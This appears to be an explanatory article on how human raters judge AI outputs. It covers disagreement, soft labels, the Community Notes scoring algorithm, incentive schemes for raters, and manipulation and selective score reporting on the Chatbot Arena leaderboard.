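*AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether an AI rater can replace a person in projects where each person labels only a few items. In simulations, models that were worse than the human raters passed less than 5% of the time. The test needed more items when there were only two possible labels or few ratings per item. A model that passes has matched the people in the sample, so if they are unrepresentative, its labels can be too.

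Some researchers try to correct the mix of raters by telling a model which kind of person to imitate. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small version of Google's Gemma to rate DIVE's images as a person of a given gender, age group and ethnicity. Its average rank correlation with that group's ratings rose from 0.024 without this information to 0.23, which is still low. The improvement was similar for every group, so the prompts may have made Gemma a better rater in general without helping it reproduce the differences between groups. Researchers could test this by checking whether the prompt for Black women predicts Black women's ratings better than the prompt for white men does.

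## What can be done when raters disagree for good reasons?

Even the right mix of raters can disagree, and how a project should respond depends on the cause. Some raters may have made a mistake, some may have understood the task differently, and some may want different things from an AI system.

### Finding the cause

One way to find the cause is to change one thing at a time and show each version to new raters from the same crowd.

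It makes sense to check first whether raters disagree because some of them don't know the relevant facts. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to clean a bathtub with bleach and then pour vinegar over it. Six raters in ten call the reply safe because they don't know that the mixture gives off chlorine gas. If new raters first read the warning on the bleach bottle, nearly all of them will call the reply unsafe. The original disagreement came from the majority's error.

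If the facts don't settle the disagreement, the next step is to change the wording of the instructions. Suppose an image generator draws a cartoon bear smoking a cigar, and raters have to judge whether the picture is harmful without being told who will see it. Raters who imagine a child say yes, while those who imagine an adult say no. Once the audience is specified, most raters agree, though they give a different answer for each audience. The instructions were ambiguous, so the remedy is to fix them and collect the ratings again. An output can be ambiguous too, for instance when raters see a chatbot's last reply without the conversation that led to it.

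When raters accept the same facts and understand the question the same way, their remaining disagreement probably reflects values. Suppose a sixteen-year-old asks a chatbot about contraception, and it answers accurately without suggesting a talk with a parent. These raters may still disagree about whether the reply is acceptable.

In real cases, it can be harder to tell whether raters differ in values or in knowledge. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable groups in Chicago, in which student raters saw less aggression than community members did. Munir and colleagues attribute this to the community members' wish to protect their neighbours, which is a difference in values. But the students may also have missed the meaning of local expressions. Explaining those expressions to a random half of the students would show how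 much of the gap came from missing knowledge.

### The case against a single label

In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged the ideas that every item has one correct label and that disagreement is a defect in the data. Munir and colleagues extend the argument in a review of 346 papers published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They conclude that majority voting discards minority views, especially on toxicity and safety, and that agreement measures such as Krippendorff's alpha penalise genuine differences of opinion. They argue that projects should record the range of judgments instead of looking for one right answer.

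The review is a qualitative synthesis, so it can't establish how often majority voting does harm. Munir and colleagues also write that the consensus typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. That may be true of many crowds, but majority voting favours whichever view has the most votes, so a different crowd would favour a different perspective.

The usual reply is that somebody has to act. A safety filter must either block an answer or let it through, and a training run needs a target. This is a good reason to make a decision, but not to throw away the votes beforehand. The best decision also depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that showing a user a reply they consider unsafe is four times as bad as blocking one they consider safe. If *p* is the share of users who would call the reply unsafe, blocking is better when

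4p > 1 − p

which means whenever *p* is above 20%. The painkiller reply, which 22% of raters called unsafe, should then be blocked even though 78% called it safe. Majority voting treats the two mistakes as equally bad. A pharmacy and a general chatbot could reasonably choose different thresholds, but only if they have the split.

### Several acceptable answers

Sometimes a rating form makes people pick one answer when they would be happy with either of two, which creates a winner they didn't intend. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence. A person might accept either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

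In Chua and colleagues' Malaysian study, each participant marked three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with a short written reason, and could accept all three or none. In 225 of the 321 sets of judgments (70%), the participant accepted more than one answer. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the support of two or more of the three participants who judged them. Chua and colleagues call the runners-up a "hidden consensus" because a method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard them.

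The 79% figure mostly reflects how willing participants were to accept answers, and doesn't show that they agreed on which ones. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Chua and colleagues also acknowledge that the AI-written answers sometimes converged on the same cautious position, so majority support for two answers doesn't always mean support for two viewpoints.

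The finding about individuals is more solid. Participants accepted about two of the three answers on average, and the reasons the paper quotes are coherent. In one case, two of three participants accepted an answer about solidarity with Gaza at work because it balanced moral principle against career obligations. All three accepted a more pragmatic answer, and a forced choice would have recorded only that answer's win.

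Asking raters which answers are acceptable doesn't identify the best one, which a developer may also want to know. Raters could answer both questions, but each output would take longer to rate.

### Keeping the split as a soft label

A soft label records the whole distribution of ratings, such as 78% safe and 22% unsafe. A developer can train a filter to reproduce it with the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the filter's probabilities are closer to the raters' shares:

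loss = −Σ (share of raters choosing the label) × ln(filter's probability for that label)

With soft labels, a filter that predicts a 78% chance of "safe" for the painkiller reply has a loss of 0.53, and one that predicts 99% has a loss of 1.02. If the developer trains on the majority label instead, the losses are 0.25 and 0.01, so training favors the more confident prediction even though the raters disagreed. Bonagiri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wright and Augenstein in which soft labels led to better estimates of uncertainty than majority labels.

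The probabilities that STABLEVAL and Dawid–Skene produce measure confidence in a single correct category, although they can look like soft labels. For the ten independent raters who split seven to three, that confidence would be about 97%, while a soft label would record 70% and 30%.

Soft labels need many raters. If 22% of a crowd would call a reply unsafe, there is a 29% chance that none of five random raters will. Soft labels also preserve mistakes. The bleach reply would get a label of 60% safe, and a filter trained on it would learn to treat the advice as probably safe. It is therefore worth checking for errors before treating a split as a range of opinion.

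### Choosing a jury

A soft label shows how many raters dissented but not who they were. Jury learning, a technique that Munir and colleagues review, keeps track of who gave each rating. A model learns to predict how different raters would judge an output. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, and the model predicts the jurors' votes.

Suppose a jury of twelve rates the painkiller reply. If two members know the tablet, the expected number of "unsafe" votes is 2 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.4, so the reply passes. If nine know it, the expected number is 6.6, a narrow majority against the reply. Munir and colleagues report that changing the jury's composition changed 14% of toxicity classifications in one study and left the other 86% the same.

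The method makes the choice of raters explicit, but someone still has to make it, and a developer could try different juries until one gives a convenient verdict. Publishing the jury's composition before running the model would make this harder. The project also has to collect personal information about its raters. The jurors' votes are only predictions, and Gemma predicted poorly how different groups would rate DIVE's images, which is a reason to check simulated jurors against real people, especially people from small groups.

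### Asking raters to talk

Discussion can resolve disagreements that no formula can, because a rater can point out something the others missed. Munir and colleagues write that disagreement over hate speech in conflict zones can reach 71%, and that only discussion among local experts can resolve it, since a single label can't convey the context. They also describe Wikibench, a platform where communities work through ambiguous labels in discussion threads.

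Discussion takes much more time than separate rating, however. Three people who discuss each of 1,000 outputs for ten minutes spend 500 hours in total, compared with 25 hours if they rate each output separately in 30 seconds. Confident speakers may also win over people who privately still disagree. A project can detect some of this by collecting independent ratings before the discussion, then asking everyone to rate again in private afterward and give a reason. A rater who changes their mind and cites an overlooked warning has probably corrected an error. If most of the changes come with no reason except that the others agreed, the new consensus is weak evidence about the output.

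Discussion is best suited to disagreements caused by errors or ambiguous instructions. When raters disagree about values, discussion may help them understand each other, but they may still disagree, and that may be appropriate.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

In Community Notes, a system on the social network X, volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other support it. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar rule for Meta's own platforms.

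According to *Community Notes by X*, an online explainer, the algorithm codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and models each one as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = baseline + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The baseline is the same for every rating. The rater term is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The note term is the support that remains after accounting for the other three, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

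The algorithm estimates all of these numbers together by bringing its predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings. It is given no information about the raters' politics, but raters who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint numbers. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that these numbers align closely with political ideology, negative for the left and positive for the right.

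Suppose 80 left-leaning raters, with a viewpoint of −1, and 20 right-leaning raters, with a viewpoint of +1, rate two notes. The baseline is 0.30 and all the rater terms are zero.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who say "helpful" (the rest say "not helpful") | 76 of 80 (95%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Right-leaning raters who say "helpful" | 4 of 20 (20%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Total supporters | 80 | 75 |
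| Note's viewpoint | −0.375 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.275 | 0.45 |

For note A, the predicted rating is 0.30 + 0.275 + 0.375 = 0.95 on the left and 0.30 + 0.275 − 0.375 = 0.20 on the right, which matches each side's actual share. Note A has more supporters than note B, but the formula attributes much of that support to viewpoint. With a threshold of 0.40, X would show only note B. In this example, the note term is the average of the two sides' shares minus the baseline, so each side counts equally even though one is four times as large.

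The real algorithm also applies a fixed penalty that pulls the note term towards zero, with the most effect when a note has few ratings. A good note can therefore fail because too few people have rated it. If the penalty has the weight of one rating, for example, note B's term would be about 0.38 (0.45 × 5/6) after five ratings with the same average, and 0.41 after ten.

This rule protects against a large group on one side, but it also gives each side something close to a veto. If 11 of note B's 15 right-leaning supporters changed their ratings to "not helpful", its term would fall from 0.45 to 0.175. A true correction can fail because one side dislikes it. Renée DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found that accurate, neutrally worded corrections of election rumours were not guaranteed to get past the raters.

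A single viewpoint scale can also miss the disagreement that matters. Raters who take blood-pressure tablets may be spread evenly between left and right. If the same formula were used to score the painkiller reply, these raters' objections would lower its score a little, but a high score wouldn't require their agreement as a group.

### Notes that never get a verdict

Most Community Notes don't get a verdict of "helpful" or "not helpful". *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports on human-written notes that had either a verdict or at least ten ratings. In June 2026, 10.4% of these were "helpful", 9.0% were "not helpful", and the other 81% remained at "needs more ratings". The undecided share of all human-written notes must be even higher, because the 81% leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings.

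The official wording suggests that more ratings would settle the matter, and sometimes they would. Among all undecided notes, 54% had fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for "helpful" status. The other 46% had at least ten ratings but not enough agreement.

X locks a note's status two weeks after its submission, so later ratings normally can't change it, even if raters no longer agree with it. Before then, the status can move back and forth. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that became "helpful" about three hours after its writer proposed it. The account it corrected then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note down, and about a day later the note had returned to "needs more ratings". The timing suggests that the appeal worked, although other raters could have contributed.

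### Rating notes written by AI

Community Notes is now also a large test of how people with opposing views rate AI outputs. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writers in September 2025. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), X added Collaborative Notes in February 2026, in which its chatbot Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to ratings and suggestions.

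Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Only 13% of the AI notes became "helpful", compared with 18% of the human ones. But AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually arrived later. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, while the human notes received 51, and the AI notes were penalized for having few ratings.

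To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes now scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. They also became "helpful" slightly more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes received better ratings than human notes across the political spectrum, but the advantage was very small among right-leaning people. On a scale from 0 to 1, their model's estimated average rating from left-leaning people was 0.75 for human notes and 0.85 for AI notes. The figures were 0.79 and 0.88 for people in the centre, and 0.73 and 0.74 for right-leaning people. Raters could see which notes came from an AI, so their attitudes to AI may have affected these figures.

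Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that X's own AI writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that became "helpful" in June 2026, though its notes received only 22% of all ratings. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, which follows the AI share from outside the company, links to a report that gives a similar figure, 50%, for eight AI bots. Among posts with a "helpful" note, 42% had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw no need to write an alternative, but some potential writers may never have seen the post.

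The writer uses few ratings partly because software screens its notes before and after people see them. SpaceXAI trained one of its writing models on what raters had found helpful. Other models discard drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, and another deletes published notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. This screening saves volunteers' time, and people still decide which of the remaining notes X shows. But a correct note that the software predicts will divide raters may never reach them, or may be deleted before many of them have judged it.

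## How do incentives change the ratings?

Volunteers rate Community Notes, but many of the safety datasets described so far came from paid raters. Projects often pay a fixed amount per task, so raters earn more per hour by working faster. At 10 cents a reply, someone who spends 30 seconds reading each one makes $12 an hour, while someone who clicks "safe" after three seconds makes $120. Many raters may read carefully anyway, but paying per task doesn't reward them for it.

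Paying raters more doesn't necessarily improve their ratings. In a 2009 study, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts varied the pay for tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. People did more tasks when each one paid more, but they didn't do them better.

### Checks and bonuses

An attention check is an instruction hidden among the real items, such as "choose 'unsafe' here". It catches people who aren't reading, but not people who skim and guess, because following an instruction takes less thought than judging a reply.

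Items with known answers test a rater's judgment as long as the mix keeps raters from passing by always giving the same answer. Suppose a project adds 20 replies with known answers to a rater's work and requires 16 correct answers. If the project draws them at random from a collection in which 90% of replies are safe, a rater who always clicks "safe" passes 96% of the time, as does a careful rater who judges 90% of replies correctly. If half of the 20 replies are unsafe, the rater who always clicks "safe" gets ten right and fails, while the careful rater still passes 96% of the time.

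The answers also have to be ones nobody could reasonably dispute. If a project used the painkiller reply as a check and counted "safe" as correct, most raters who know the tablet would fail and most others would pass, so the project would lose the raters whose judgment it most needed.

In randomized experiments on Mechanical Turk, published in 2015, Chien-Ju Ho, Aleksandrs Slivkins and colleagues found that bonuses for accurate work improved quality only on tasks where more effort could produce better work. The bonus had to be large enough to notice, but the exact standard for earning it mattered less. By the same logic, a bonus might get a rater to finish reading a long reply, but it can't give them the knowledge needed to judge a claim about drug interactions.

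In 2011, Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared a wider range of financial and social incentives on a content-analysis task. Most had weak effects. Workers were more accurate when they had to think about how their peers would answer and their pay depended on it.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Pay per task also rewards raters who hand the work to an AI tool. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. In a follow-up study, the estimate was about 30%. Asking workers not to use a language model and disabling copy and paste cut that share by about half.

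Attention checks are unlikely to solve the problem. In 2025, Sean Westwood reported that an AI agent he built to answer online surveys passed 99.8% of the checks.

The 2023 estimates of chatbot use are old given how quickly these tools change, and they come from a task that involved writing summaries. Clicking "safe" or "unsafe" is less work than writing, so raters may be less tempted to use a chatbot. But a click leaves no text to examine, so a project would have more trouble detecting chatbot use. If many raters consult the same chatbot, their ratings are no longer independent.

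### Why paying for agreement fails

When nobody knows the right answers, a project might pay raters for matching each other. Suppose 90% of replies are safe and two careful raters are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. They match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of replies. If one of them stops reading and always clicks "safe", they still match on 82%, because that is how often the careful one says "safe". If both do this, they match every time and earn the most. Reading therefore doesn't raise a rater's pay, and it lowers it when the other rater always clicks "safe".

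In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed subtracting the agreement that two raters reach on unrelated items:

score = match on the same reply − match on two different replies

Each match counts as 1 and each mismatch as 0. To get the amount to subtract, the project compares one rater's answer on a reply the partner didn't see with the partner's answer on a reply the first rater didn't see. A rater who always clicks "safe" agrees with the partner as often on different replies as on the same reply, so the average score is zero.

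| What the two raters do | Match on the same reply | Match on different replies | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | 82% | 70.5% | 0.115 |
| One reads, one always clicks "safe" | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Both always click "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both copy the same chatbot, which calls 18% of replies unsafe | 100% | 70.5% | 0.295 |

This is the same subtraction as in the top half of Cohen's kappa, which also gave Ben no credit for marking everything "safe".

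Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that there are two possible labels, that items are interchangeable before anyone rates them, that raters do better than chance when they try, and that their mistakes are independent. Under those assumptions, honest effort is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone, and no other equilibrium pays more. Uninformative equilibria still exist. If everyone else always clicks "safe", a rater who reads carefully is also paid zero on average, so nobody has a reason to start reading.

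The last row of the table is more worrying, because copying a chatbot pays more than twice as much as honest work. The guarantee doesn't cover raters who share a source of answers unrelated to their own reading. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown made the general objection in 2016 that paying for agreement can make raters' work worse if they can all see something that lets them agree with little effort. They recommend having a trusted person check a sample of the answers. Anyone who suspects their raters of using AI tools has good reason to follow that advice.

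The scores are also noisy. In this example, a careful rater's average over 100 replies would typically be off by about 0.06, so a few careful raters would score below zero. Each rater would need to rate several hundred replies before the score was a fair basis for pay.

### Answers that are more common than expected

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, works on a single item. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns

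information score = ln( actual share / predicted share )

Suppose 40% of raters call a reply unsafe when the crowd predicted 25% would. Each "unsafe" answer then scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and each "safe" answer scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. (Prelec uses a geometric average of the predictions, which this example ignores.) Raters also lose points for inaccurate predictions, so they have a reason to predict carefully.

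An honest rater can expect to do well because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who thinks a reply is unsafe expects more "unsafe" answers than other people do, so they expect others to underpredict that answer.

Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy turned the same idea into an aggregation method in 2017. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer whose actual share exceeds its predicted share. In the example, it picks "unsafe" although 60% of the crowd said "safe".

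That can be the right choice if the minority knows something the majority doesn't. Suppose the 40% know about a drug interaction and realise that most people don't, so on average they predict that 40% will say "unsafe". The other 60% have never heard of the interaction and predict 15%. The average prediction is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 15% = 25%, below the actual 40%. Prelec and colleagues report that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote across questions on topics such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices.

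But the rule can't distinguish hidden knowledge from a hidden misconception. If 40% of raters wrongly believe that a vaccine is dangerous, and the crowd expects only 25% to, the rule labels an accurate reply about the vaccine unsafe. If the question is about values, a surprisingly popular answer shows only that raters misjudge each other's opinions.

The theory behind the truth serum assumes a large crowd whose members start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. The serum also has uninformative equilibria. If everyone else answers at random and predicts an even split, both answers earn zero, so a rater gains nothing by answering honestly.

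Shaw and colleagues' experiment gives the truth serum some practical support, since it was one of the schemes they tested. These classic tests used factual questions and content analysis, so any benefit for ratings of AI outputs is a guess. Trying it on such ratings would take little extra work, because Rastogi and colleagues already asked DIVE's raters how harmful others would find each image. Asking them what share of raters would call the image unsafe would supply the missing prediction.

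### Careless votes

Open platforms don't pay their voters, so nobody earns more by rushing. Nobody earns anything by reading both answers, either. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated careless voting by giving random labels to some of the 55,000 votes in a public Chatbot Arena dataset. They followed three of its 64 models:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
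|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

Two of the three models moved five places when 10% of votes were random. But Llama-2-13b-chat first fell and then rose, which suggests chance rather than a steady bias. Random votes favour no model. They add noise and pull every win rate towards 50%, so a model that wins 60% of its battles would win 59% with 10% random votes. Each model appeared in only about 1,700 battles on average, which already gives an ordinary sampling error of 16 rating points or more, so models in the crowded middle of the table can easily change places. A leaderboard with many more votes per model should move less.

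Zhao and colleagues say they have no way to estimate how many voters are careless. Removing people who disagree with the others would probably remove conscientious voters too. When the researchers had four computer science students compare answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and no time limit, chance-corrected agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across 20 comparisons of model pairs and criteria, such as reasoning and writing style. They suggest looking at each user's overall ranking of the models instead, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. Asking voters for a short reason might also discourage random clicks, though it would reduce the number of votes.

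### Manipulated votes

A dishonest voter with a favourite is more dangerous than a careless one, because the dishonest votes all favour the same model. Zhao and colleagues also simulated this on the public dataset. When 10% of the votes (about 5,500) went to the favoured model, Llama-2-7b-chat rose from 21st to 17th, Mistral from 36th to 29th and Llama-2-13b-chat from 39th to 28th. With 1%, two models rose by two or three places and Llama-2-7b-chat dropped by two.

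The researchers also tested the live site in October 2024, and it accepted 100 of their automated votes. They voted "tie" every time to avoid distorting the rankings, so the test showed a gap in the site's defences at the time but did not demonstrate a change in rank.

In larger simulations, a smaller share of the votes was enough to change a model's ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly a thousand votes could promote or demote a model in an offline copy of Chatbot Arena that lacked bot protection and other defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used about 1.7 million past votes and reports that hundreds of new ones could improve a model's ranking. Even 900 new votes would be only about 0.05% of that total. A small group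 can have a large effect if it is consistent, as with the organised minorities in the naming games. But manipulation still takes far more votes than the two whose deletion changed first place.

These experiments show that manipulation was possible, not that anyone had done it. Arena has also changed its defences since then. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on the changes, and three of the paper's authors are founders of Arena, so the team had both inside knowledge and a stake in the result. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and a system for detecting malicious users. The paper says that a further human-verification test and user logins were being added, and estimates that the defences together make an attack much more expensive.

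In September 2025, Arena added a filter that removes votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026, it began applying its vote filters more consistently, and it reports that this changed the rankings very little. That result doesn't show how much the rankings are distorted by bad votes that look normal. A filter for unusual patterns could also remove votes from honest people with unusual tastes.

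### Choosing which score to publish

The companies being rated also have an incentive to influence the ratings, and some ways of doing so break no rule. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about two million battles and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, then published only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found 16 more from Meta on the leaderboard for images.

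Picking the highest of several scores gives an inflated score even if all the versions are identical, because the winner is usually the one with the luckiest votes. The table shows how many points too high the best score would be on average if the versions were identical and each score had the usual margin of error.

| Identical versions tested | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
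| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

In its reply to the paper, Arena puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the last figure. Singh and colleagues give much larger numbers from a simulation, but these conflict: in their summary, ten versions add about 100 points, while in the main text, 20 versions add about 50. Arena correctly objects that the size of the effect depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues chose.

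Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names in a live test. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. Both sides are correct, since a company that publishes the better score is exploiting ordinary noise.

Real versions differ from each other, so part of the gain from picking the top scorer is genuine. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and each version gets 1,000 votes. The best observed score will be about 46 points above the average version, of which about 35 points are real and 11 are luck. This supports Arena's argument that testing helps companies find the model people like best, but the comparison is still unfair to a company that tested only one version.

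The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response did not address companies testing dozens of models and quietly withdrawing the ones that did badly. He argues that allowing this encourages companies to game the ratings and deprives the public of useful information about the withdrawn models.

Llama 4 shows how much a leaderboard entry can differ from the product. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison, Arena described the version Meta entered as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. According to The Decoder, the standard version did much worse when Arena added it.

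### What was secret, and what has changed

Arena denies that its testing policy was undisclosed and says it published the rules in March 2024. According to a passage that Willison (2024) copied that April, companies could test unreleased models anonymously. The passage doesn't mention testing many versions at once, so the scale of private testing wasn't public. In its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly in future that testing many versions was allowed.

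Arena also says that companies can submit as many versions as they like if there is capacity, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, led the study. Singh and colleagues disclose this and say that Cohere had tested no private versions before starting the paper's experiments.

Another dispute is mostly about what counts as an open model. Arena says the study put open models at 8.8% of the data when the true figure is 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues report 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose weights are public under more restrictive terms. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure.

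The unequal split of data could matter because companies can train on it. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model's ratings from human voters would improve.

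Arena has since adopted some of the recommendations, as a comparison with its rules of April 2026 shows:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private versions | Private results go to the company, and only publicly available models appear on the leaderboard |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Companies may test several versions if Arena has capacity, with no stated limit |
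| List all the models removed from battles | A public list records them |
| Choose pairings mainly to reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with more battles for new and leading ones |

The rules also address cases like Llama 4's. A company that gives Arena's users early access to a model and wants it ranked before its wider release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

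Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model that it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. New votes dilute the luck but may not remove it all. Suppose a model is 22 points too high after its first 1,000 votes. If those votes stay in the calculation, another 2,000 would still leave it about seven points too high, about as large as the gap between first and second place on the text leaderboard in November 2026. Starting the count again at release would remove the lucky votes. With either approach, readers still wouldn't learn how many versions a company tried.

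### Selling services to the companies it ranks

Arena began as a university research project, but it now earns money from some of the companies on its leaderboard. In September 2025, it began selling AI laboratories and other businesses detailed analyses of how its users rate their models. LMArena (2026) announced that the service had passed $30 million in annualized revenue by December, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. By June 2026, the figure was $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). Customers pay according to use, so they can spend less at any time.

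Arena has a conflict of interest similar to that of credit rating agencies, which take fees from the companies whose debt they rate. It has a reason to keep large laboratories happy, and its choices about filters, style adjustments and pairings can affect scores. When it first took investment, LMArena promised to remain "neutral, open, community-driven". It also has a commercial reason to keep that promise, because its analyses would be worth much less if people stopped trusting the rankings.

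None of this shows that a payment has ever changed a rank. Arena publishes its ranking code but only some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of the process but can't recompute the full leaderboard. If Arena also published a list of its customers and the number of private versions each had tested, researchers could check whether paying companies get more tests or more battles than similar companies that don't pay.

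## Would the same raters give the same labels later?

Even honest, careful raters may judge the same output differently a month later. If their answers vary at random, the raters are inconsistent. If their answers shift in one direction, for example because they have become more willing to call replies unsafe, this is called label drift. Each tag's share on Delicious settled early, but that showed only that more tags from the same period would barely change those shares.

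Inconsistency partly cancels out across many outputs. If ten replies in 100 switch from "safe" to "unsafe" and ten others switch from "unsafe" to "safe", the unsafe share stays the same. If 15 switch to "unsafe" and five to "safe", it rises by ten points. This comparison works only if the project chooses which outputs to re-rate without regard to their first label. If it re-rates only the replies first labeled "unsafe", every switch will be to "safe", even if the raters' standards haven't changed.

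### How often people repeat themselves

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One of the answers drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that gap could be due to chance, but the researchers then tested their models only on the clear preferences.

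If we ignore ties, a repeat rate of 68% has two very different explanations. Each person might lean 80–20 towards one answer in every pair, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or people might have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Every choice is some evidence of the person's taste under the first explanation, but most choices are random under the second. A third rating from each person wouldn't distinguish them, because both explanations predict three matching answers on 52% of pairs. A fourth would start to, because the first predicts a two–two split on 15% of pairs and the second on 24%.

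More concrete questions may produce steadier answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again after a delay, in reverse order. They gave the same score in 19 of 24 cases for similarity of meaning and 16 of 24 for overall similarity. Experience may also help. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), graders marked the same student answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The instructor's two sets of marks agreed more closely (weighted kappa 0.82) than any undergraduate's.

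In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored texts for subjectivity twice. Their second scores had correlations of only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores, and 0.68 with each other. They may have come to share a standard. But the re-rated texts included some on which their first scores were more than 50 points apart, and extreme disagreements tend to shrink by chance when texts are scored again.

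One weakness of repeat ratings is that people may remember their earlier answers. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) suggests a check that needs no repeats. Someone who prefers answer A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. A person choosing at random would break this rule on a quarter of all triples. The check can reveal random choices but not drift, because a rater's preferences can be transitive in January and again in July even if they have changed.

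### Are unstable answers preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the ratings used to train chatbots don't reflect genuine preferences. They borrow the idea of a "non-attitude" from Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that when people were asked some political questions more than once, their answers were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway.

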